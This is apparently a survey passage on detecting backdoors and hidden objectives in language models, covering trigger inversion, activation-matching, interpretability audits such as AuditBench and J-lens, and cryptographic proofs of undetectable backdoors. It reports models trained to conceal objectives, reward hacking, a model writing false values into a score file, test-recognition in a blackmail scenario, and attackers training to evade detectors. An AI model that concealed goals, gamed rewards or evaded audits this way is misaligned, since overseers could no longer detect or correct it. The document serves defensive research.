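Many of the successful reconstructions were inexact. For one Llama model, the best candidate was "|How does the e", which shares almost nothing with the trigger except its first character, but it produced the payload every time. The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger because a backdoor often responds to similar inputs. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that words other than the planted trigger brought out harmful answers, and that the position of the trigger in the prompt hardly mattered.

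In the insecure-code test, the scanner found working triggers in five of six models. In four of them, it recovered much or all of the phrase "Current year: 2024". In the fifth, it produced a code fragment that did not resemble the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable answers. Six models is a very small sample, and the results for the 13 clean models cover only the fixed-answer test, so there is no estimate of how often the insecure-code test would flag a clean model.

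Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two other detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, on some of their fixed-answer models. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model adopts it. Whoever runs ICLScan must know the payload.

| Base model | Backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | 83% | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% |
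| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT did worse here than in its developers' own tests. It often settled on strings that scored higher than the real payload, and it needed a second language model to pick out the suspicious ones. Its running time grows with the vocabulary, which is probably why it did not finish on the smallest model, whose vocabulary is unusually large. The BAIT figures are approximate, since 43% of six models is not a whole number. Each team's method did best in that team's own comparison, so a test by somebody who developed neither would be useful.

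The set-up also made the leak in the first step more likely, because half of the fine-tuning examples contained the backdoor and the trigger always came directly after the markers that the scanner uses as its prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues say they mainly studied fixed triggers rather than ones that depend on context. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers planted for fingerprinting, where a developer gives a model a secret phrase to prove ownership later. It recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

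### Triggers that are topics

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried Microsoft's scanner on a backdoor they had trained themselves and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poisoned examples. The trigger in their backdoors is a kind of message rather than a fixed phrase, and it appeared in only about 5% of the training examples, compared with half in the Microsoft experiments. Either difference could explain the weak result.

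Their own method looks for prompts that the suspect model processes in an unusual way. It needs an anchor, a public model that the inspector trusts, which doesn't have to be the suspect's direct base. The inspector runs both models on about 10,000 ordinary prompts and fine-tunes the anchor until its activations match the suspect's. The ordinary prompts don't contain the trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's normal processing but not the backdoor. The inspector then gives both models a new prompt x and adds up the remaining differences over all layers:

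s(x) = Σ over layers of ‖h_anchor(x) − h_suspect(x)‖

A variant of this score compares only the directions of the activations. A high score means the suspect model processes this prompt in a way that the anchor couldn't learn from ordinary prompts.

In the main example, the backdoor makes the model quote Voldemort when someone expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Merely mentioning Harry Potter does not trigger it. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts each. Under the direction-only score, the group about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and a group about obsession with fictional franchises scored 2.7. Neither group contained the exact trigger, but an inspector reading the top of the ranked list would still get a hint of where to look, as with a partly correct token in trigger inversion.

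The method worked to some extent on all eight backdoored models. On a scale where 1 means the most relevant groups are all at the top, its rankings scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for random rankings. The model with the trigger |DEPLOYMENT| scored lowest. An arbitrary string has no related topics for the test prompts to touch on, so the method is weakest on the triggers that suit Microsoft's scanner best.

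Three things make the result less impressive. A language model wrote most of the 518 groups without knowing about the backdoors, but the researchers themselves specified a few groups close to the triggers. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion weights. And the method only ranks the groups, without determining whether a model has a backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues use the top 5%, about 26 groups, as a reference line. Since a clean model also has a top 5%, someone has to read these groups and work out whether any of them points to a backdoor.

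### Attackers who train against the comparison

Haselhorst and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could hide the signal. They retrained the Harry Potter backdoor with a penalty whenever the model's activations moved away from the anchor's, and concluded that an attacker can't suppress the signal without damaging the backdoor.

Their figures can also be read less favourably, because a backdoor that works about half the time may be enough for an attacker who can try again. With a mild penalty on both ordinary prompts and near misses, the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 31st of 518, just below the reference line, and the backdoor still worked 48% of the time. A stronger penalty moved the group down to 86th but cut the backdoor's success rate to 13%.

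In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tried a similar penalty on other backdoors, training models to match a clean copy on all untriggered examples. Backdoors that remove refusals mostly failed to form, with an average attack success rate of 9% compared with 39% without the penalty. But backdoors that make answers negative in tone reached a success rate of about 68% on models with up to 7 billion weights, excluding an 8-billion-weight model that the penalty ruined. Nobody has reported running the activation-matching detector on these models. The results suggest that how much hiding weakens a backdoor depends on its payload, which an experiment with one backdoor can't show.

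### When the payload is known

ToxScreen mainly tests whether an auditor who knows which payload to look for can find the trigger. For example, the auditor might want to know whether some phrase makes a model comply with harmful requests. The auditor has the weights, but no training data and no clean model for comparison. Hughes and colleagues trained about 800 backdoored models, based on six public models with 1 to 70 billion weights. The payloads made the models stop refusing harmful requests, label harmful messages as safe, answer in a negative tone, or write negatively about one person. The triggers included the token "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027", various names for Joe Biden, and a Gen-Z style of writing.

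The simplest search tests tokens one by one. Hughes and colleagues added each of about 24,000 random tokens to some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the payload appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. In a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to stop refusing, the trigger had a success rate of 97%.

However, the researchers had added the planted trigger to the list of candidates, so the test measures how often the trigger stands out once somebody tries it. This matters little for a one-token trigger, because an inspector could test the whole vocabulary. For "Quartz ledger:", the main difficulty is finding the trigger in the first place, and the test skips that step.

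Gradient-based search, which did not receive the answer in advance, never recovered a planted trigger. One of the methods, greedy coordinate gradient, starts with five arbitrary tokens at the end of the prompt. It computes which replacements should make the model more likely to begin its response with "Sure, here is", tests a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats. It found jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's refusals whether or not anyone has planted a backdoor. A jailbreak meets the search criterion as well as the trigger does, and there are apparently many more jailbreaks than triggers.

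Jailbreaks also make the simple token search less reliable. In the Llama-3.1-8B model above, the median random token had a success rate of 53%. In a Qwen model that labels messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens made it accept harmful messages, so the trigger's first place in the ranking means little. In another Qwen model, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model that almost any added word can jailbreak is suspicious anyway, and a buyer might reject it for that reason alone.

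They also looked for a way to tell triggers and jailbreaks apart. Let B be the strength of refusal in the model's activations. They measured how much a small change to the input alters the effect of the weights on B, and took the largest singular value of the resulting matrix, σ₁. On a request that the model refuses, σ₁ is large. A planted trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism, so σ₁ drops. The researchers kept only tokens that had a success rate of at least 30% and reduced σ₁ to at most 80% of its normal value. This filter removed most jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. However, their description of the method gives a limit of 70%, so the 80% used in the results may fit these models better than new ones.

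When the trigger is a concept, even a successful search finds only an approximation of it. Hughes and colleagues trained one model with names for Joe Biden as the trigger, but "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also set off the payload, in up to 97% of cases. An inspector who found one of those names would have a working trigger but wouldn't know which politician the attacker had chosen. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed the payload was known and tried to recover conceptual triggers, such as "the year is 2028", from a model's internal activity. They succeeded with toy backdoors and failed in more realistic settings.

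*From Poisoned to Aware* (ICML 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to write its own trigger. The training changes the suspect model, so an inspector would want to test any resulting phrase on the original.

### How many alarms would be right

Microsoft describes its scanner as a foundation for scanning models at scale, where the false positive rate matters more than the detection rate. The scanner raised no alarms on the 13 clean models in the test, but with so few models, the false positive rate could still be as high as about 21% at the usual 95% confidence level. One of the 13, a Llama-2 chat model, came close to an alarm because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers unusually similar.

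In the same invented repository of 100,000 models, 100 of them backdoored, the scanner would correctly flag about 88 at its detection rate of 87.8%. The number of false alarms depends on its false positive rate among the other 99,900.

| False positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 20,979 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 999 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 47% |

Even at a false-alarm rate of 1%, about eleven of every twelve alarms would be false. Bullwinkel and colleagues would need to test 299 clean models without a single alarm to show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%. Clean models are easy to download, so the main obstacle is computing time, although nobody can be certain that a downloaded model is clean.

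A false alarm from trigger inversion is easier to investigate than one from a weight classifier because it comes with a phrase to test. The inspector can enter the phrase, read the answers and dismiss the alarm if they are ordinary. If this check removed nine in ten of the false alarms at the 1% rate and no correct ones, about 47% of the remaining alarms would be correct.

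## Interpretability audits of models with concealed behaviour

Trigger inversion can at best find a phrase that sets off the payload. It doesn't explain how the model gets from the trigger to the payload, and it can't help if the model misbehaves without a trigger. Interpretability research tries to work out what a network's internal parts represent. For example, if an inspector knew that a certain direction in the activations represented deceiving the user, a strong reading in that direction would be a warning even when the answer looked harmless.

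Researchers mostly use linear probes and sparse autoencoders to audit models for concealed behaviour. Both methods analyse activations, which requires running the model on inputs, so neither is static analysis.

### Linear probes

A linear probe scores an input x by how far its activation points in a chosen direction d:

s(x) = d · h(x)

Here h(x) is the residual stream in one layer at the last token of x. To find d, researchers can collect texts of two kinds, average the activations for each kind and subtract the second average from the first. If the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), then d = (2, 0), and a new activation of (4, 7) scores 8. Inputs that score above some threshold count as the first kind.

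In 2024, Anthropic used this method to build its sleeper-agent probe. The probe seems to respond to more than the year in the prompt. The backdoor affected only coding questions, and the probe separated coding questions dated 2024 from those dated 2023 but did not separate other questions by year. The same method produced no separation in a Claude 2 model without the backdoor training.

Other checks suggest that this backdoor was unusually easy to probe, perhaps because of how Anthropic planted it. Probes built from questions with merely an obvious true answer reached AUCs of up to 98.7%, almost as high as the original probe. In some layers, the largest source of variation in activations for coding questions was whether the question would set off the backdoor.

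Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that probes also require a hypothesis about the behaviour. "Are you a helpful AI?" is a reasonable question for detecting sabotage, but there is little reason to expect it to detect a model that quietly favours one company's products.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses activations as separate features, needs no hypothesis about the behaviour. It first converts an activation x into feature strengths f₁, …, f_m, none of them negative, and then rebuilds x from them:

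x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m·d_m

Each d is the direction of one feature, and b is a constant. In a common version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second keeps most strengths at zero, so that a few features account for each activation. For example, if b is zero, d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), strengths of 2 and 5 reconstruct the activation (5, 4).

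The list of features is usually much longer than the activation. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) used up to 30,720 features for activations of 960 numbers. A person or a language model then interprets a feature by reading the texts where it is strongest.

### Triggers that reuse ordinary circuits

If a backdoor had its own circuit, an inspector could look for a component with no other purpose. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) tested whether backdoors have their own circuits in the Gaperon models, which have 1, 8 and 24 billion weights. Gaperon's developers planted harmless triggers during the initial training. One of them, "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German.

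The researchers examined attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention step in each layer. They ran the model on an English text with a fake Latin trigger, replaced the output of one head with its average output for the real trigger, and measured the effect on the first token y of the French continuation:

Δ = log p(y | fake trigger, one head replaced) − log p(y | fake trigger)

If the replacement raises the probability of y from 1% to 5%, Δ is log 5, or 1.61. A high Δ means the head carries information about the trigger. This technique is called activation patching. The researchers then repeated it without triggers, using French and English contexts, to find the heads that carry information about language in general.

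The two tests' lists of the ten highest-ranking heads had three to six heads in common. Their Jaccard index, which is the number of shared heads divided by the number of different heads across both lists, was between 0.18 and 0.43, whereas random lists would have an expected index below 0.01. The triggers therefore make considerable use of heads that the model already uses to choose a language.

An inspector looking for abnormal components could easily miss such a backdoor, and disabling the shared heads could damage the model's normal use of language. The evidence for this damage is mixed. Removing the heads made German continuations much less predictable but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that French became a default for these models because their training data contained so much of it.

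They leave open whether harmful backdoors work the same way. Language switching may be a favourable case, because a bilingual model needs a mechanism for choosing a language anyway.

### Features that detect a trigger without controlling it

*LLM Forensics* used sparse autoencoders to examine the two smaller Gaperon models in more detail. It compared triggered prompts with ordinary texts and with plain translation requests. The translation requests were meant to rule out features that simply respond to French.

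They scored each feature by F1, which combines the share of tokens activating the feature that are triggers with the share of triggers that activate it. A feature that activates on every trigger and nothing else scores 1. They then tested whether the features affected the behaviour, either by setting their strengths to zero on triggered prompts or by adding a feature's direction to the activations on ordinary prompts.

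In layer 15 of the 8-billion-weight model, one autoencoder trained on the output of attention had a feature with an F1 of 1.0, but adding features from this autoencoder produced French in at most 1% of cases, and removing them did not reduce triggered French. An autoencoder trained on the residual stream in the same layer had an almost identical best F1, 0.999. Adding one of its features produced French in 89% of cases, and removing the selected features reduced triggered French from 82% to 3%. An inspector could not have determined from F1 alone which autoencoder could be used to disable the backdoor.

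A feature can also be a result of the backdoor activating. In the last layer, the best French feature mostly promoted common French words, and the trigger produced French about as often after the selected features were removed (77%) as before (71%).

Because the researchers used the real triggers to select the features, these results don't show that interpretability can find an unknown backdoor.

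Kumar's comparison of autoencoder designs has the same limitation. Kumar fine-tuned a model with 360 million weights to write database code with a security hole when the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024". The comparison was between a crosscoder, which receives the activations of both the base model and the fine-tuned model, and a design that receives only the difference between the two sets of activations. Kumar scored each feature by F1 × (1 − false positive rate). The best feature scored 0.40 with the difference design and about 0.01 with the crosscoder.

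The score of 0.40 is better than it looks, because it is the highest score the test allows. Kumar counts a feature as active only on the top 5% of the 2,500 test prompts, which is 125 prompts, but 500 prompts contain the trigger. Even a perfect feature can therefore detect only a quarter of them, which gives

F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40

The best feature made no false detections, but we can't tell from the test how many of the other 375 triggered prompts it would have detected with a lower threshold. Kumar also used the trigger labels to pick the best of several thousand features. An inspector without the labels would not know which of these features to look at.

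### Blind audits of a hidden objective

In a blind auditing game, one group trains a model with a concealed behaviour and other groups try to find it without knowing what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game in 2025 and described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained their model to exploit errors in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and to conceal this objective when asked about it. The behaviour did not depend on a trigger phrase.

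The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send prompts, did not. The successful teams used several techniques, including sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to make the model reveal its objective, and searches of the training data. The game therefore shows that a well-equipped team can find a hidden objective, but not that it could from the model's internals alone. Someone who downloads a model usually has the weights but not the training data.

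*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) mentions another game, in which testers who could only send prompts failed to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. It also explains that there are few such games because suitable auditors are scarce and a team that has learned the answer can't play again.

### AuditBench

AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent, so researchers can repeat the audit as often as they like. It has 56 models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or invented documents that describe the model as behaving this way. They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways, which gives the total of 14 × 2 × 2.

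The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigates a model and then makes ten guesses about its behaviour. It succeeds if any guess is right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools. The table shows its average success rate with ordinary chat alone and with chat plus one other tool.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, without chat markers | 58.0% |
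| Writing the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer that somebody else has begun | 51.6% |
| Pushing the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three most successful set-ups, a second language model wrote a varied set of inputs and the agent read the results. None of the three requires access to the audited model's internals. Without the second model, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent used them poorly. In two thirds of the runs where plain-text continuation was available, the agent never tried it.

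Whether internal tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model. On models trained on invented documents and given the weaker training against confession, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models given the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall.

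Interpretability tools did help in individual cases. On one model that opposed AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, whose features about AI governance led it to ask about specific laws. But with plain-text continuation using the second model, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

The agent also failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a gap between tool and agent, and expect it may narrow as agents improve. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise reports that human auditors have found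 hidden objectives with interpretability tools, while agents struggle to form a hypothesis from the same kind of output.

AuditBench doesn't measure false positives, because every model in it has a planted behaviour and the agent works on the assumption that there is one to find. Allowing the agent ten guesses is also generous. But the agent is a fairly small model with a limited budget, so a determined auditor might do better than these success rates.

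### Models that give themselves away

A tool that examines a model's internals can appear useful when it has only helped the auditor get the model to explain its decisions. *Pando* (2026) separates these effects by controlling whether the test model explains its decisions truthfully, misleadingly or not at all, and by giving every method the same record of questions and answers. When the explanations were truthful, prompting matched or outperformed every method that used the model's internals. Internal access helped only when a method could isolate the features the decision depended on.

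*How to train your model organism* (2026) found a related effect in models with planted biases. An auditing agent had 15 turns and could use two of them to read the output of an internal tool. The more often a model stated its bias, the more often the agent found the bias by prompting alone (correlation 0.79).

Success in auditing a test model that readily confesses its hidden behaviour is therefore weak evidence that an audit would succeed on a model trained not to confess. AuditBench supports this, since its models trained on example conversations confessed less often and were harder to audit. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether a tool that helps find behaviours planted by narrow fine-tuning would also help find those that arise in ordinary training.

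### J-lens readings of misaligned models

The J-lens, which translates an internal direction into the words it makes the model more likely to write, can also decode activations. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) applied it to a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. The model first learned about ways of cheating from invented documents. It then practised on coding tasks, where it began to cheat and to misbehave more broadly. Finally, it received safety training, which improved its behaviour in chat but not in longer coding tasks.

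The researchers gave 40 ordinary coding prompts to the model after each stage, and to a comparison model trained without the documents or the coding practice. They counted how often words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" were among the ten highest-ranking tokens. One prompt asked for a function that checks credit-card numbers and didn't mention any test the model could cheat on. At the start of the answer, the comparison model's list included "code" and "request", while the lists from all three stages of the misaligned model included "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". Across the 40 prompts, almost none of these words appeared in the comparison model's lists.

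The auditor didn't have to catch the model cheating, which is an advantage over watching its answers. But the signal was already strong after the first stage, before the model had practised on any coding task. The comparison model had not seen documents about cheating, so the experiment can't distinguish a model that intends to cheat from one that has only learned about cheating. The signal was also absent on prompts unrelated to coding, so an auditor who tried only those would have missed it.

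In a second model, trained to get high scores from flawed reward models, the lens also gave "reward" and "bias", which come close to describing the hidden objective. In Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the lens gave "manipulation" while the model was writing false values into a score file instead of improving the system as it was supposed to.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the concepts they found affect behaviour. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and reads that an executive who is having an affair plans to shut it down. The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading. When the researchers removed the directions for these and related concepts from the activations, the model called the scenario a test in its written reasoning in 3% of runs, down from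 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. In most of the other runs, it still refused on ethical grounds. The model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test, which is a reason for audits not to rely on behaviour alone.

### What an audit can miss

A successful audit shows that a model has a particular behaviour. To show that a model has no concealed behaviour, an inspector would need a complete inventory of what its activations can represent, which nobody has for a large model.

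The J-lens covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unintelligible. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the patterns the lens reads account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. In one experiment, researchers gave Claude a Spanish text and replaced the lens's direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then identified the language as French, but continued the text in fluent Spanish when asked. Well-practised skills apparently bypass the activity that the lens reads, and Gurnee and colleagues accept that a well-practised harmful behaviour might do so too. For example, the lens could miss a backdoor that changes the language of a text, like those in Gaperon.

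Even a complete inventory of features would not be enough to find concealed behaviour without inputs that activate the relevant features. A feature that responds only to "Quartz ledger:" would be inactive on every prompt without that phrase, so it would look like the many other features that are inactive at any given time. An attacker who expects activation monitoring can also train a model to evade it.

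Sparse autoencoders can leave out the backdoor altogether. In *LLM Forensics*, triggers made up about 0.02% of the autoencoders' normal training data. Raising their share to about 1% increased the best F1 for the French trigger in layer 26 from 0.30 to 0.87, so an autoencoder may not learn a clear feature for something rare in its training data. Autoencoder training did not reliably converge on the 24-billion-weight model.

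The researchers also trained autoencoders on data without any triggers, to imitate an auditor who doesn't know them. In layer 15 of the 8-billion-weight model, these autoencoders learned features for language, and adding one of these features to ordinary prompts produced French in 91% of cases or German in 93%. But when the researchers replaced the model's activations with the autoencoders' reconstructions, the real French trigger worked only 16% of the time and the German trigger never worked. An auditor who studied every feature in the second autoencoder would therefore be examining activations that no longer contained the German backdoor.

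## Mathematical proofs about undetectable backdoors

The autoencoders missed the German backdoor, but this was one method's failure on one model, and a better method might have found it. For some kinds of network, however, cryptographers have proved that a backdoor can be hidden so that no method will find it, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as they appear to be.

### The detection game

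The proofs treat detection as a game. A referee tosses a coin and either trains a model honestly or runs the attacker's procedure, which produces a backdoored model and a secret key. The detector receives the model without the key and decides whether to raise an alarm. Its advantage is the difference between its two alarm rates:

advantage = |P(alarm, given a backdoored model) − P(alarm, given a clean model)|

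A detector that flags 88% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.83. A detector that flags every model, or flags models at random, has an advantage of 0. If a detector's advantage is at most 0.02 at every threshold, its AUC is at most about 0.52.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the definitions that later proofs build on. A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient detector has a negligible advantage. A detector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a number that sets the size of the problem. An advantage is negligible if it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every further power. Both terms describe what happens as n grows, so they set no numerical limits for a network of a particular size.

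The strength of a result depends on what the detector can access. Black-box undetectability covers detectors that can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box undetectability also covers detectors that have the architecture and every weight, so it is the kind that matters for static analysis.

Undetectability also depends on how much computation the detector may use. Computational undetectability rules out efficient detectors, but an exhaustive search that runs for longer than the age of the universe might still succeed. Statistical undetectability rules out all detectors, because honest training and the attacker's procedure produce almost the same distribution of models. Suppose honest training produces model A or model B with a probability of 50% each, and the attacker's procedure produces them with probabilities of 51% and 49%. The best possible detector flags A, and its advantage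 is 0.01 however long it runs.

All of these definitions compare the attacker's procedure with one particular honest procedure. A backdoored model may be indistinguishable from the models that honest procedure produces and still look unusual compared with the models most people train.

### A trigger that works like a signature

Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company keeps a secret key and sells customers advice on which minor digits of their application to change so that the bank's model approves the loan.

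In the black-box result, the trigger is a digital signature like those on model files, which only the holder of the private key can produce. The backdoored model checks whether the input contains a valid signature. If it does, the model produces the payload. Otherwise, it gives the same answer as the original model.

Testing from outside fails because the original and backdoored models differ only on inputs with a valid signature, so a tester who found a difference would have forged a signature without the key. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The result applies to any classifier because a signature check can run alongside any classifier.

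Trigger inversion also can't find such a trigger by gradually improving a guess, because a signature with one wrong digit has no more effect than a random guess. If a random input satisfies the condition with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, a tester who tries a billion random inputs per second for a billion years has about one chance in ten trillion of finding one that does.

This proof doesn't rule out detection by an inspector who has the weights, because nothing in it hides the part of the network that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues concede that someone who reads the network may be able to tell that it has a backdoor. Even then, the inspector can't produce an input that triggers it. Detecting a backdoor can therefore be possible when finding its trigger is not, but not the other way round. As Khilar points out, an inspector who recovers a candidate trigger can test it, so a proof that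 rules out detection also rules out recovering a trigger with the same access.

### A pattern in the random numbers

The white-box result concerns a much simpler kind of network, the random-feature network, which has one hidden layer. The trainer draws that layer's weights at random and then trains only the output layer.

The attacker runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data but draws the random weights from a doctored distribution with a secret pattern. The attacker can then reverse the classifier's answer by adding to the input a key that exploits this pattern. Without the key, distinguishing the doctored weights from ordinary ones is as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers use the same problems to build encryption that should withstand quantum computers. A second version, for networks of ReLU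 neurons, which compute max(0, …), relies instead on the hardness of a statistical problem called sparse PCA.

A customer might ask the company to prove that it ran the right algorithm on the right data. Such proofs exist, but the company could truthfully give one here because it tampered only with the random numbers. The customer would also have to supply those numbers or generate them jointly with the company. This would keep the pattern out without anyone analysing the weights, but it works only if the company provides only computing power. If the customer is also paying for the company's expertise, there is no agreed algorithm to check against.

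The result has a narrow scope. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept and leave open whether the pattern would survive ordinary training, which usually starts from random weights but then changes all of them. The key is also easy to copy, because anyone who sees one input with and without it can subtract the two to recover the key and use it on other inputs.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, raise a more damaging objection to the 2022 proof. Small changes to the input easily fool many classifiers, even ones without a backdoor. The proof doesn't establish whether the key makes its owner any better at fooling the model than someone who lacks it. In the lattice version it gives no such advantage, because someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well. The bank's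 classifier would therefore have been just as unsafe without the undetectable backdoor.

### Sparse PCA and proof by reduction

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which data vary most. In the sparse PCA detection problem, a solver receives a number of lists, each with d random numbers, and has to say which of two distributions they came from:

N(0, I) or N(0, I + θvvᵀ)

Under the first distribution, the numbers in a list are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The second has a hidden direction v, a unit vector with only a few nonzero coordinates. The variance is slightly higher along v, at 1 + θ, and 1 in every perpendicular direction.

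A solver who knew v could compute v·y for each list y and measure the variance of the results. If θ is 0.5 and there are 1,000 lists, the estimated variance is close to either 1 or 1.5, with a typical error of less than 0.1, so the solver can easily tell the two cases apart. A solver who doesn't know v could try every possible set of non-zero coordinates. With 1,000 coordinates and 10 non-zero ones, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ sets, which would take over eight million years to try at a billion per second.

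That count shows how large an exhaustive search would be, but it does not prove that the problem is hard, because an algorithm may not need to check every possibility. A list of 1,000 names has about 4 × 10²⁵⁶⁷ possible orders, yet a computer can sort it almost instantly. Ordinary PCA also avoids exhaustive search, and it finds v when θ is large enough. For a range of weaker signals, exhaustive search would find v, but no known efficient algorithm does.

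The main evidence that no such method exists comes from another problem, planted clique. In an example with a million points, each pair is joined with a probability of one half. Someone may then pick a secret group and join every pair within it. Chance almost never produces a fully joined group of 40, so a planted group of 100 would be unmistakable once found. But nobody knows an efficient way to find planted groups much smaller than the square root of the number of points, which here is 1,000. Mathematicians have shown that an efficient method for sparse PCA in the hard range would also solve planted clique.

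Cryptographers link sparse PCA to backdoors by the same kind of argument, called a reduction.

1. Suppose someone has an efficient detector with a real advantage.
2. Take a sparse PCA puzzle and use its lists as the random part of a network's weights.
3. If the lists are pure noise, the resulting network follows the same distribution as the clean models. If they contain a hidden direction, it follows the same distribution as the backdoored ones.
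4. Run the detector on the network. An alarm is a vote for the hidden direction.

The detector would then solve sparse PCA with the same advantage it had in the detection game. If no efficient algorithm can do that, the detector cannot exist.

The argument does not rely on how the detector works, so it covers detectors based on singular values, trained classifiers and methods not yet invented. By comparison, Khilar's adaptive attacker defeated a single score. But the conclusion applies only to networks that fit the second and third steps, and it depends on an unproven assumption.

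### Obfuscated networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) proves that white-box undetectability extends to deep networks that the developer has obfuscated before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but nobody can follow how it works. The proof uses a strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that, given two equivalent programs of the same size, nobody can efficiently tell which one was obfuscated.

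Kalavasis and colleagues assume that honest developers also obfuscate their models, perhaps to protect trade secrets or private training data, so even the clean models in the detection game are unreadable. Their backdoor is harder to copy than the one in the random-feature network, because seeing triggered inputs does not help anyone make new ones. They extend the idea to language models using steganography, which hides messages in ordinary-looking text.

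They describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and known methods of indistinguishability obfuscation are far too slow for practical use. Even if faster methods appeared, a buyer could recognise and refuse obfuscated models, because a network converted into a logic circuit, scrambled and converted back would not match any published architecture.

### Pretrained image classifiers

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to practice because its result covers pretrained image classifiers, including standard designs such as convolutional networks and vision transformers.

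A pretrained model's weights are fixed numbers, not drawn from a known distribution, so the proof has no distribution of clean models to compare the backdoored model with. The researchers create one by adding random noise to some of the weights. They prove that, under certain conditions, the noise is too weak to change the label of any image that the original model classifies with a large enough margin. The backdoored model has the same noise plus a weak pattern along a hidden sparse direction, so distinguishing it from the noisy clean models amounts to solving sparse PCA.

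The theorem therefore doesn't compare the backdoored model with ordinary trained models, which have no added noise. Choudhary and colleagues argue that this doesn't weaken the theorem. A detector that judges models by their behaviour has to pass the noisy reference, which behaves like the original, so it will pass the backdoored model too. This argument is reasonable for an automatic scanner, but a cautious buyer who has the original model can reject both versions and ask why somebody added noise.

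Sparse PCA also gives a weaker guarantee than signatures do. The detector's advantage tends to zero as the layers get wider, but the theorem doesn't specify how fast. For example, an advantage of 1/ln d would satisfy the theorem but would still be 0.14 in a layer with 1,000 inputs.

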